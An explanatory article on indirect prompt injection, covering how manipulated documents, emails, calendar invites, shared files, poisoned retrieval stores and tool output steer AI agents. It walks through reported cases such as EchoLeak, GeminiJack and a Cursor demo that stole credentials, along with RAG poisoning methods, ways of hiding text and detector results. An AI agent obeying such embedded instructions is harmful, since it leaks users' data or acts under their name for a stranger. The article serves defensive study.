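# Manipulated documents and AI agents: how document sharing and the power to act raise the risk

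## How text in a document can become an instruction to an AI system

In an indirect prompt injection attack, the attacker writes text meant to steer an AI system and puts it in a file, email, web page or message that the system will later read on someone else's behalf. This text is called an embedded instruction, whether it is hidden from people or visible, and a document that contains it is called a manipulated document. The systems at risk are large language models, which produce text by predicting what comes next, and the assistants that companies build on them.

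Suppose a buyer receives three proposals for a maintenance contract and asks her AI assistant to compare them. Between the delivery terms and the warranty, one supplier has inserted a sentence telling any AI assistant that reads the file to present his bid as the best match. If the assistant follows this instruction, the buyer gets a slanted comparison that looks like an ordinary one. If the assistant can also search her files and send email, the supplier could instead tell it to send him the rival bids. He doesn't need a password or a way to break into her systems, because she invited him to submit the proposal.

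*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar case. An outside provider could write only the content attached to its own product and knew nothing about the user, while the assistant, running on GPT-5, had ordinary access to the user's notes and preferences. Compared with neutral content, steering text in the product content raised the rate at which users chose that product by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments. The provider could therefore influence the choice without changing the assistant or its permissions. However, other language models played the users, and the product always met the user's core requirements, so the results are weak evidence of how often human buyers would be misled.

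### One stream of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words converted into numbers. Its context window is all the text it processes to produce its next output. For the buyer's assistant, that means the developer's standing instructions, the buyer's request, the text of the proposals and whatever the assistant has already written. Software joins these pieces into one sequence, and the model uses the whole sequence to calculate which token should come next.

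A language model predicts the next token, and nothing in that calculation enforces a boundary between instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with SQL injection, an older flaw in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name, and the database executes it. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the outside value separately so that the database engine never interprets the value as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

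Role tags mark whether each stretch of text came from the system's developer, the user or an outside source, and training teaches the model to give each role a different weight. But the tags are tokens in the same stream as the text they label. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

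In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how role tags affect a model's internal activations. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads these activations, on identical passages that differed only in their role tags. They then applied it to text that was written like a user's message but tagged as tool output. The probe still classified the text mainly as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. The probe's measurements predict attack success because they were taken before the model generated anything, but other differences between the texts could also contribute to the correlation.

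Models also confuse the sources of text when nobody is attacking them. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) gave 20 models 300 editing tasks in which a user pastes a text and types a stray remark on the line below. In one case the user remarked that they had barely slept, and DeepSeek V4 Pro added a sleepless night to the edited text. Every model made this mistake in some cases, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. The rate was 19.0% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 32.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Markers around the pasted text cut those three rates to 2.0%, 3.0% and 11.7%, and an added instruction to leave out anything beyond the markers cut all three to zero. The error is the reverse of an injection, since the user's words end up in the document. The experiment is evidence that models infer where a document ends from weak cues,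 and that labels help a good deal when no adversary is trying to defeat them.

Whether better training could ever make the separation perfect is a theoretical question, and Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it could not. A model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and the word "send" gets the same vector whether the user or the supplier wrote it. Take any internal representation and ask whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

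error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two groups of representations lie, from 0 when they coincide to 1 when they never overlap. At a distance of 0.98, even an ideal classifier would mislabel one item in a hundred. For single tokens the overlap is certain. For the later representations, which have absorbed the surrounding context and on which the model's decisions depend, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and cite successful published attacks in its support. Their argument therefore rules out a guarantee, on that assumption, and leaves open how often a given model will fail. It also exempts designs that enforce the separation by other means, for instance a program outside the model that decides which actions may go ahead.

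### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the user types text intended to override the developer's instructions. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and in most early cases people used the direct form to get chatbots to reveal their hidden instructions or drop their content rules. In indirect prompt injection, the instruction is in content that the model reads. The user, who is the victim, triggers it with an innocent request such as "compare these bids".

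Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form of prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would be the person prompting the model. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that a model connected to a search engine or a mailbox takes in text from strangers, and they demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and test applications they had built on GPT-4. When Bing Chat was open in a browser sidebar, text on a web page could influence the model even if the user could not see it. They sorted attacks by how the text reaches the model: an attacker can plant it for a system to retrieve, send it, for example by email, or trick a user into pasting it in. Their categories and diagnosis still hold, although the systems tested are long out of date.

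### Agents, tool calls, connectors and authority

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and can call tools. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. In each round, the model either stops or chooses a tool and its arguments. Software runs the tool and adds the result to the context window, and the model chooses again using the longer context. A chatbot that summarises a pasted file goes through this loop once. An agent comparing bids might open the proposals, look up the suppliers' accounts, check last year's contract and draft a reply, and everything it reads normally stays in the window until the task ends.

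A model acts through tool calls, which are structured requests. It writes out the name of a tool and its arguments, for example a mail function with a recipient and a message, and ordinary software carries out the request. That software can check that the address is valid and that the account may send mail, but it has no record of which sentence in the context window prompted the call. Without tools, the user becomes the model's hands and carries out its suggestions one by one (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*), which is slow but keeps a person involved in every action.

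Many of an agent's tools come from connectors, which are links that let an AI system search or change a user's mail, files, calendar or business applications. The agent's authority is what it may read, change and send through these links. It usually works with the user's own access rights. With those rights, the buyer's assistant can open whatever the buyer can, including folders unrelated to the tender, and it sends messages from her account under her name.

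Many connectors now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The project's site, Model Context Protocol, compares it to a USB-C port, which connects many kinds of device. The specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), distinguishes hosts, the applications in which the model runs, from servers, which offer data and tools, and clients, the components inside a host that link it to the servers. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers download the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times as often as at the start of the year, and Claude's directory lists over 950 servers. These are company figures, and the downloads include automated installations, but the growth is clear. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that, by its own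 specification, MCP cannot enforce consent or tool safety. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that agentic systems bring risks that established cyber defences do not adequately address.

### Who may direct the agent

In the buyer's case, the agent's authority comes from the user, who gave it her access so that it would do her work. The supplier who wrote the document has her permission to send her a proposal, but not to direct her agent. Wang and colleagues make the same point about their providers, whose permission to publish content gives them no authority to direct the agent that reads it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sets out the usual ranking of whose instructions an agent should follow, with the developer first, then the operator, the user and finally the environment, which includes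 every outside document. According to Chu, most agents return tool results to the model without marking how far to trust them, so the lowest-ranked source can end up steering the agent's plan.

Computer security has an older name for this, the confused deputy problem. Someone who lacks certain privileges induces a component that has them to act on that person's behalf. David C applies the term to language models and calls them inherently confusable.

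The ranking leaves some cases open, because documents are full of legitimate instructions and a user may want her agent to follow some of them. For example, she may ask it to complete a tender form according to the notes on the form. The agent's authority to follow those notes comes from her request and extends only as far as that request. Her request may cover an instruction to send the completed form to a certain address, but not an instruction to send last year's contracts there. Even an agent that knew the source of every word would therefore have to judge what the user had asked for. A filter that removed every instruction would also remove the notes the agent needs to complete the form.

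### Why malware scanners have nothing to match

A computer virus is a program that does damage when a computer executes it. Virus scanners look for the byte patterns of known malicious code or for suspicious behaviour when a file runs. The supplier's proposal contains neither, because it is a normal document with one extra sentence in English, and it is harmless in a word processor. Scanning for the sentence is not very effective either, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, as David C notes of filters that block known phrases.

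Greshake and colleagues nonetheless wrote that prompts can "act as malware", and in one respect the comparison holds. A language model that treats an embedded instruction as an order plays the part that the processor plays for a virus, and they foresaw emails whose instructions make an assistant send them on to others. The difference lies in what a scanner can inspect. The sentence becomes harmful only in combination with a particular model, a particular request and a particular set of tools, none of which are in the file. (A file can of course carry ordinary malware as well, and a scanner may catch that.)

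### What the expected harm depends on

The risk over a given period, say a year in one company, can be written as a product:

expected harm = documents read × share that are hostile × exposure rate × compliance rate × loss per success

| Factor | What it measures | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents read | Readings by AI systems; one file that ten assistants open counts ten times | Document sharing; agents that search for and open files themselves |
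| Share that are hostile | Fraction of those readings in which the document is manipulated | Sharing with strangers; targets worth attacking |
| Exposure rate | Fraction of runs on such documents in which the agent reads the embedded instruction | Agents that open whole files and follow links |
| Compliance rate | Fraction of exposed runs in which the agent carries the instruction out | Weaker models or defences; attacks fitted to the target |
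| Loss per success | Damage when the attacker's goal is reached | Agency: more tools and wider authority |

Document sharing mainly raises the first factor. It raises the second only if the additional documents come from less trustworthy people, and sharing more among a company's own staff may even lower it. Agency mainly raises the last. A chatbot misled by a proposal gives bad advice, which the buyer may ignore, but for a system with tools, David C puts the impact at the worst that could happen if the attacker were given those tools directly. Agency also affects the earlier factors, since an agent left to research suppliers will open pages that no person chose. Multiplying the exposure rate by the compliance rate gives the attack success rate, provided that carrying out the instruction achieves what the attacker wanted.

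Multiplying five averages would give the right answer only if the factors varied independently, but the way an agent is exposed to an instruction affects how likely it is to comply. Wen and colleagues grouped attacks on undefended agents by the round in which the embedded instruction first appeared. In four-round tasks, instructions that appeared in the first round succeeded 60.53% of the time, compared with 15.38% in the second, 5.88% in the third and 0% in the fourth. Wen and colleagues attribute this to early text staying in the context window, where it can influence every later decision. The groups may also contain different tasks, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

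Averaging risk across agents gives too low an estimate when the agents that read more hostile text are also easier to attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent reads 1,000 outside emails, of which 1% are hostile, and attacks on it succeed 10% of the time. Another reads 1,000 internal files, of which 0.1% are hostile, and attacks on it succeed 1% of the time. The expected total is 1.01 successful attacks, but averaging the two hostile shares and the two success rates before multiplying gives about 0.6. An estimate of harm made this way would fall even further short if the agent that reads outside mail can also make payments, and attackers have good reason to look for that agent.

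## How outside documents reach an agent

The buyer gave her assistant the supplier's proposal by uploading it. Other routes require less action from her, and some let a stranger put text where the agent can read it without her noticing.

| Route | Who can write to it | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | Whoever wrote or edited the file | Picks the file and hands it over |
| Email and attachments | Anyone who knows the address | Asks about her mail, or lets an agent sort it as it arrives |
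| Calendar invitation | Depends on the calendar's settings; possibly anyone who knows the address | Asks about her appointments |
| Shared drive | Colleagues, and outsiders if the company lets them share files in | Asks for something that a search of the drive might find |
| Indexed store | Anyone whose text enters the index, such as staff, wiki editors or the owners of copied websites | Asks a question |
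| Web page | Anyone who can publish a page or post a comment on one | Asks for research; the agent picks the pages |
| Code repository | Maintainers, contributors and, on many public projects, anyone who reports a bug | Asks the agent to work on the code |
| Tool output | Whoever wrote the data that the tool returns | Sets any task for which the agent calls the tool |

### Uploads, email and calendars

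When a user uploads a file, she at least knows that her assistant will read it and which supplier it came from. She can judge the supplier but can't vouch for every line, because a proposal may include a parts list from a subcontractor she has never heard of.

When an agent reads a user's email, the user no longer chooses which documents it receives. Anyone with her address can put a message in her mailbox unless a spam filter stops it, and the attack then only requires her to ask the agent an ordinary question about her mail. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, required only a single email from the attacker.

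Calendar invitations work in much the same way. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants through emails, invitations and shared documents. In the calendar attacks, they put the instruction in the title of a meeting. When the user asked what was coming up that week, the assistant fetched the titles and the instruction entered its context. In one run the assistant then deleted an appointment, and in another it opened the windows of a flat.

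A Google Calendar setting determines whether invitations appear from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has accepted by email. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default, and they note that the known-senders option may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts. That option also would not stop an attack by a colleague, an employer or a former partner. Google learned of the attacks in February 2025 and has since added confirmations for sensitive actions, checks on links and software that looks for injected instructions. Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical and judged that such defences could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. Both ratings are their own, and they ran every attack on their own accounts, so the work is evidence that the route was open in early 2025 but provides little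 information about how open it is now.

### Files that arrive without notice

A shared drive contains the user's own files and files that other people have shared with her, and a search covers both. Lakera, which sells security software for AI systems, built a demonstration that relied on this. The victim was a developer using Cursor, an AI code editor whose agent can search for files and run programs. He had linked Cursor to Google Docs through an MCP connector.

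The attacker, who needs no account at the target company, starts by sharing a large number of documents with people there, under titles that would suit any project. Google Docs lets him do this without notifying the recipients, and the documents become searchable at once, both through the connector and through Google's own tools such as Gemini. When the developer later asks Cursor to fetch the latest technical requirements, the agent searches the drive, finds one of the planted documents among the genuine ones and reads it, though the developer has never opened it or heard of its author. In Lakera's demonstration, the embedded instruction led the agent to download and run a program that collected the developer's passwords and access keys.

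The attack depended on two choices the developer had made earlier. He had switched on the Google Docs connector, which was enough for the document to reach the agent. He had also put Python, a programming language, on Cursor's list of commands that run without approval, which made the theft possible. By default, Cursor asks before it runs any command. Lakera argues that people tire of these requests and approve whole languages in advance, which allows every program written in them to run.

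Lakera calls this a zero-click attack, which is fair in that the developer clicked on nothing harmful, although he did have to ask for a document. The undated write-up includes no count of how often the agent picked a planted document over a real one, or how often it followed the planted instructions, so the demonstration shows only that the attack can work. The connector and the sharing feature both behaved as designed, so there was no bug to fix. An administrator can restrict sharing to trusted domains, which blocks strangers but not an attacker who has taken over a partner's account.

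Researchers at Noma Labs found a similar route into Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for company data, and named it GeminiJack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that the hidden instructions could be in a document, a calendar event or an email. An employee's routine search triggered the attack, according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*. Google has fixed the flaw.

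### Web pages, code and tool output

On the open web, an attacker can publish his own page or add text to someone else's. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) cites a conservative estimate that attackers could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Often the attacker doesn't need to tamper with anything, because a supplier is entitled to write his own product page. A buyer who asks an agent for a market overview sees the finished text and may never learn which pages the agent opened.

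A coding agent reads documentation, comments and bug reports along with the code. Maintainers of a public project normally review changes before accepting them, but a bug report is visible as soon as a stranger submits it. The report reaches the agent when a user asks it to fix the bug.

Tool output is the broadest route, since it includes everything a connector returns. The Hacker News (2025) reported a flaw that Aim Security's researchers found in Cursor. If a developer had installed an MCP server that fetched outside data, text planted in that data could redirect the agent and run commands with the developer's privileges. Cursor fixed the flaw in July 2025. A tool's risk depends on who can write the text that appears in its results. A customer-support tool that returns whatever customers have typed is riskier, for example, than a currency converter that returns one company's numbers.

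### How retrieval picks a document

A company may hold millions of documents, far more than fit in a context window. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the standard way to give a model the few passages it needs.

1. Split. Software cuts each document into chunks of limited length.
2. Index. An embedding model turns each chunk into a single vector, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The software stores the vectors in an index.
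3. Match. When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector as well. The software scores every chunk by its closeness to the question and keeps the k best, often five or ten.
4. Insert. The software copies those chunks into the context window beside the question, and the model writes its answer.

The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

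similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

where q is the question's vector and d the chunk's. The score runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the two texts. Who wrote the chunk does not enter into it, and Chu accordingly describes retrieval systems as built for relevance, with no regard for trustworthiness. This favours an attacker. A genuine travel policy covers many cases in the company's own vocabulary, so it matches any single question only fairly well. A planted text can be written around one question that employees are likely to ask, and it will then lie closer to that question than the policy does.

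Zou and colleagues turned this into an attack in 2024. For the attack to work, a planted text must score high enough for the software to retrieve it, and it must lead the model to the attacker's answer once it is in the context window. They added five texts per question to a store of 2,681,468 texts and got the answer they wanted 97% of the time, without seeing the store or querying the retriever. But Korn (2026) points out in *Architecture Matters* that the system retrieved only five passages per question, so the planted texts could crowd out every correct source.

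Newer work places tighter limits on the attacker. *ToxicRAG* (2026) and Korn both allow only one planted document per target. Korn ran 921 questions against a Wikipedia collection of about the same size, with GPT-5-mini as the model. His systems retrieved ten passages per question, so at least nine were genuine. He compared a plain passage that stated a wrong answer with a tailored one that also repeated the question and portrayed the correct sources as outdated. The first row of the table covers all the questions. The other rows cover only those that the system answered correctly when nothing had been planted.

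| | Plain passage | Tailored passage |
|---|---|---|
| Planted passage retrieved | about 61.5% | about 100% |
| Wrong answer, single search | 30.7% | 81.9% |
| Wrong answer, agent that searches as it sees fit | 9.4% | 43.8% |

These planted passages contain false facts, not instructions, but an embedded instruction has to get through the same search. The results also fit the product of exposure and compliance. The single-search system retrieved the plain passage 61.5% of the time and, when it did, gave the wrong answer 49.3% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives 30.3%, close to the overall wrong-answer rate of 30.7% that Korn measured. Tailoring the passage made retrieval nearly certain and raised the rate of wrong answers after retrieval to 81.9%.

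In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) planted untailored instructions in 11 collections, and the search never returned them for an ordinary question. This is consistent with Korn's 61.5% because Korn's plain passage was about the question, whereas an order to an AI system is usually about something else and so scores low. Many attacks that look alarming in a laboratory skip this obstacle because they start with the instruction already in the context window.

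The obstacle is cheap to remove. For less than a dollar per question, Chang and colleagues added a few words chosen to bring the text close to a target question. The text then reached the top five almost every time in most collections, and usually more than 80% of the time in the hardest ones. The size of the collection, from 26,000 documents to 8.8 million, made no visible difference, but competition from genuine documents did. In one large collection, the fifth-best genuine document scored about 0.82 on questions where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded. A company is therefore most exposed on subjects it has written little about.

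This result has limits. The attacker had to know or guess which embedding model the target used, and text prepared with one small model from the Qwen family reached the top five only 10% of the time on OpenAI's. The attacker also had to anticipate the question, although in most collections the attack worked nearly as well when the question was reworded. Chang and colleagues did not test hybrid search, which usually adds keyword matching, or reranking, in which a second model scores the results again. Many companies use one or both, and either might lower the figures. Splitting documents into chunks can also help. *Confundo* (2026) finds that earlier attacks worked only on documents too short to be split, because splitting separates parts of the planted text that must work together. It then develops planted text meant to survive splitting, so splitting is not a reliable defence.

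### The arithmetic of volume

Suppose a fraction p of incoming documents is hostile and an agent reads n of them. Each document is harmless with probability 1 − p, all n are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n, and so

chance of at least one hostile document = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Documents read | p = 1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 9.5% |
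| 10,000 | practically 100% | 63.2% |

The 1% rate is roughly what a study of submitted résumés suggests, and other kinds of document may be manipulated far less often. A lower rate only delays the problem. For any small rate p, an agent that has read 1/p documents has about a 63% chance of having encountered at least one manipulated document.

The formula assumes independence, meaning that one hostile document doesn't make the next more likely to be hostile. Real attacks break this assumption. Suppose the same 1% of documents is hostile, but they come in blocks of ten from a single sender, as in a flood of shared files. A hundred documents are then ten blocks, and the chance of meeting at least one hostile block is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6% instead of 63.4%. The expected number of hostile documents is one in both cases. With clustering, fewer agents meet hostile documents, but those that do meet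 more of them, so a company-wide average is a poor measure of the risk to an employee whom someone has targeted.

An attack can also fail after the agent reads the hostile document. If 10% of these attacks succeed, p falls from 1% to 0.1% when counting only successful attacks, and the chance of at least one successful attack in a hundred documents is 9.5%.

### When the agent chooses what to read

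The buyer who gives a chatbot three proposals has set n to three. If she instead asks an agent to find out whether the suppliers are reliable, it may read their websites, some customer reviews, last year's correspondence and a few pages linked from these. She chose none of these documents, and n may reach dozens for a single request. Some agents act without a request, such as the proactive assistants that Wang and colleagues tested, which decide when to offer help and look up the user's notes to do so.

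The documents an agent reads are also not a random sample of those available. In Korn's experiment, the passage written for a question was one of about 2.68 million texts, yet it was among the ten search results nearly every time. For an agent that searches, p is the hostile share of the search results, which an attacker can push far above the hostile share of the store.

Agents often rewrite the user's question before they search, but a planted text tailored to the original wording can still appear high in the results. Chang and colleagues tested this on the Enron emails, a public archive of a real company's mail, with agents running on GPT-4o, now an old model. They planted one email for each of ten common questions. The tailored emails reached the top five results in nearly every run, while emails that simply repeated the question did so 56% of the time in one of the tasks. In the worst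 case, a team of several agents ran code that copied the user's private keys in 80% of runs.

Being able to keep searching also helps the agent. Korn's searching agent gave the attacker's answer about half as often as the single-search system, perhaps because it could look for confirmation elsewhere. But he recorded exposure only for the agent's first search, so his figures leave out any hostile text that later searches brought in. *KidnapRAG* (2026) examines those later searches and finds that repeated searching makes an agent more robust against simple planted answers, but that planted documents can redirect what it looks for next, gradually leading it to the attacker's material. More searching therefore increases exposure but reduces compliance with crude attacks, and which effect is larger depends on how well the attacker has prepared.

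### Is the exposure growing?

The claim that risk is rising depends on both agents and outside documents becoming more common. There is decent evidence that agents are. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June. Among organisations with revenue of more than $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The growth is therefore concentrated in large firms, which also tend to have the most files and outside partners.

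The kind of work matters too. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* highlights the same survey's breakdown by function: 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering. Knowledge management largely consists of finding and summarising documents, and both Cursor cases involved software engineering. The figures rely on respondents' descriptions of their employers, and "scaling" can cover anything from one department to the whole company.

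Anthropic reports that developers download MCP's software kits four times as often as they did at the start of 2026. This suggests rapid growth in connectors, but downloads don't show how many connectors are in use or how many of those access outside text.

None of these figures measures the exchange of documents. A firm could double its agents but use them all on its own invoices, and its exposure to outsiders' documents would hardly change. Testing the second trend, growth in document exchange, would require counts over several years of the files that outsiders share with a company's staff and of how many of those files agents open. Without those counts, the trend remains an assumption. Exposure can rise even if document exchange isn't growing, because a file that its recipient would once have left unopened may now turn up in every search the recipient's agent makes.

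## How instructions are hidden in documents, and how many have been found

Researchers have begun to estimate what share of résumés, web pages and software projects contains embedded instructions. To do this, they have to find the manipulated documents, many of which look normal on screen. When the buyer opens the supplier's proposal, she sees the page that her PDF viewer draws, but her assistant usually receives text that a program called a parser has extracted from the file. Most hiding methods rely on differences between the page and the extracted text.

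### The visible page and the extracted text

A PDF stores each page as a series of commands that set a font, size, colour and position and then draw characters. A viewer carries out all the commands, but a simple parser collects the characters and ignores most of the other settings, so white text on a white page comes out exactly like black text. Web pages can also hide text, because browsers don't display comments and hidden elements that are still in the page's source.

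PDF researchers knew of this mismatch before language models were widely used. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) traces it to PDF Mirage, a 2017 attack that used PDFs whose visible content differed from what online services extracted. Later work found that PDF readers can display the same file differently. Language models made the problem worse because they may follow instructions in the extracted text.

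The hiding methods fall into four broad classes:

| Class | Where the text is | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | On the page, but in a colour, size or drawing mode that makes it invisible | Blank space |
| Geometry | Off the page, cut off at an edge or underneath another element | The rest of the page |
| Encoding | In characters with no visible shape, or in a font that displays different characters from those stored | Nothing, or other words |
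| Metadata and markup | In a part of the file that viewers don't display, such as a comment or a document property | Nothing |

People who hide text in real documents mostly use simple methods. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, collected 15,387 embedded instructions from web pages and server responses. About 70% were in places a browser never displays, such as comments, metadata and the headers a server sends ahead of a page. When the text was part of the page itself, people most often hid it by giving it a colour close to the background.

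Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, found a similar preference on GitHub, a platform for developing software. They searched the README (introductory) files of two million popular projects. In 107 projects, the file contained hidden text meant for AI systems, and 105 of these used comments. Because many attack demonstrations use invisible characters, Nakibly and Babo also decoded all 1,797 stretches of them by hand. Nearly all were harmless, such as parts of emoji or Persian spelling, and only one contained instructions for an agent reading the file. A search for hidden text will miss any instructions left in plain view in a README.

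### What a plain-text copy leaves out

Many AI systems flatten a document, converting it to plain text before the model or any filter reads it. Flattening discards the text's colour, size, position and drawing mode, which could have shown that a passage was invisible to a person. A hidden list of programming skills then looks the same as a visible one. A filter that receives only the plain text has to judge the list by its wording, although it was suspicious because of how it appeared on the page.

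Flattening a page to plain text also seems to make models more likely to follow instructions in it. Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 distinct instructions from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the instruction in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with the page's HTML code and 0.2% with the server's complete response. Part of the gap arose because the longer formats exceeded some models' context windows. Errors ended 20.3% of the HTML runs, compared with 0.7% of the plain-text runs. But leaving out the failed runs raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%, so most of the difference remains.

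### A controlled test of detectors

Thienpreecha and Subramanian built the CrackedPDFs collection to test whether software can detect hidden instructions before a system flattens the file. One program generated 4,983 one-page documents, such as memos, invoices and course handouts, from fourteen templates. A second program added hidden text to copies of them. Of the 29,322 PDFs in the collection, 9,774 contain an injection and 19,548 are harmless.

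The harmless files include matched controls, which are variants of the same base documents with no injection. Without these controls, a detector could score well by learning traces of the generating software that are unrelated to hidden instructions. For the same reason, all variants of a base document were kept together in either the training files or the test files.

The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged files that do contain an injection) with recall (the share of injected files that the detector flags):

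F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Detector | What it examines | F1 on 2,919 test files |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | Drawing commands and cleaned text | 0.960 |
| XGBoost, a learned model | Drawing commands | 0.651 |
| Fixed rules | Known warning signs | 0.623 |
| Logistic regression, a simpler learned model | Drawing commands | 0.502 |
| PromptGuard, Meta's injection filter | Extracted text | 0.390 |
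| Word-frequency model | Extracted text | Perfect, but failed the audit |

The hybrid detector found 971 of the 973 injected files and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones. It also gave every injected file a higher score than its matched control. PromptGuard, which had only the flattened text, found about a quarter of the injections. The models that used only drawing commands also did poorly, so information about how the text was drawn helps mainly when combined with its content.

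The word-frequency model weighted each word by how often it occurred in a file and how rare it was elsewhere. Its perfect score was misleading. The injecting program had wrapped every hidden text in a fixed marker and a label so that the researchers could check that the injection had worked. An audit found these markers, which a real attacker would not include, among the words the model relied on most. The researchers removed the markers from the hybrid detector's input. They also retrained that detector on randomly shuffled training labels, and its ability to rank files fell to chance, as it should if the original result reflected a real difference between the files.

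Thienpreecha and Subramanian do not claim that their detector is robust outside the laboratory. All the injected files came from one program and all the harmless ones from another, and the test included no scanned pages and no attackers who adapted to the detector. In a harder test, they left one family of hiding methods at a time out of the training files and tested the detector on that family. The detector still did well on several families, but when the arrangement of otherwise ordinary text spelled out the instructions, it ranked the injected file above its control in only 42.4% of pairs, which is worse than guessing.

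The proportion of alarms that are correct also depends on how many files contain an injection. In the test, a third of the files did, and 93% of the detector's alarms were correct. If 1% of 10,000 files contained an injection, a detector with the same error rates would raise about 100 correct alarms and 400 false ones. A company would then have to check about five flagged files for each real injection it found.

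### Résumés

People have a clear motive to hide text in documents that an AI system scores. In 2025, some researchers hid prompts in their manuscripts to influence AI-assisted peer review. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe such reports as largely anecdotal and systematically count cases in résumés.

One study examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment software company hireEZ, dated July 2019 to December 2025, with names and contact details removed. Its main detector looks for text that a reader could not see, then asks a language model whether the hiding looks deliberate. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

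To check the detector, Zhang and colleagues reviewed samples by hand and built a second detector that compares an image of each page with the extracted text. All 100 sampled résumés that both detectors flagged were real cases, but only 60 of the 100 that the main detector alone flagged were. The researchers estimated the main detector's overall precision at 86.1%. If that holds for the whole collection, about 1,750 of the flagged résumés were real cases, or 0.9% of the collection.

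Zhang and colleagues call 1% a conservative lower bound because the detector may miss some hidden text. They reviewed 100 résumés that both detectors had passed and found nothing hidden, but that sample is too small to settle whether the detectors miss hidden text. If the detectors had missed hidden text in 2% of the résumés they passed, a sample of 100 would still contain none of those cases about 13% of the time, and the true total would be about three times the estimate.

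In more than 90% of the flagged résumés, the hidden text consisted of keywords, such as skills or invented experience, meant to improve the applicant's match with a job. Only about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained a hidden instruction. The keyword trick is older than AI screening. The researchers found it in résumés from 2019, when applicants were probably trying to influence ordinary search software.

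The share of manipulated résumés has recently fallen. In the part of the collection that goes back to 2019, it stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. But *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, a Duke University article (Kingery, 2026), reports that the number of manipulated résumés rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. These findings can both be true if the number of applications grew roughly tenfold, since the share in the recent part of the collection fell from about 1.5% to 1.0% over those months.

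According to Kingery, for ethical reasons the researchers chose not to test whether the hidden text changed hiring outcomes. Some applicants may not have known about the text, because they had used a template that already contained it.

### Detecting and cleaning files

General injection filters did badly on the résumés. Zhang and colleagues tested three of them on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which were manipulated. PromptGuard detected 5 of the manipulated résumés, PromptArmor detected 7, and DataSentinel detected 87 but also flagged most of the harmless ones. A list of skills contains little that a filter looking for commands would detect.

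Checking the file itself works better and can be cheap. The main résumé detector took 1.35 seconds and cost about $0.0001 per file, because it sent only suspicious passages to a language model. The image comparison had higher precision (92.7%), but it took about 25 seconds, cost 134 times as much, and sometimes reported visible text as hidden.

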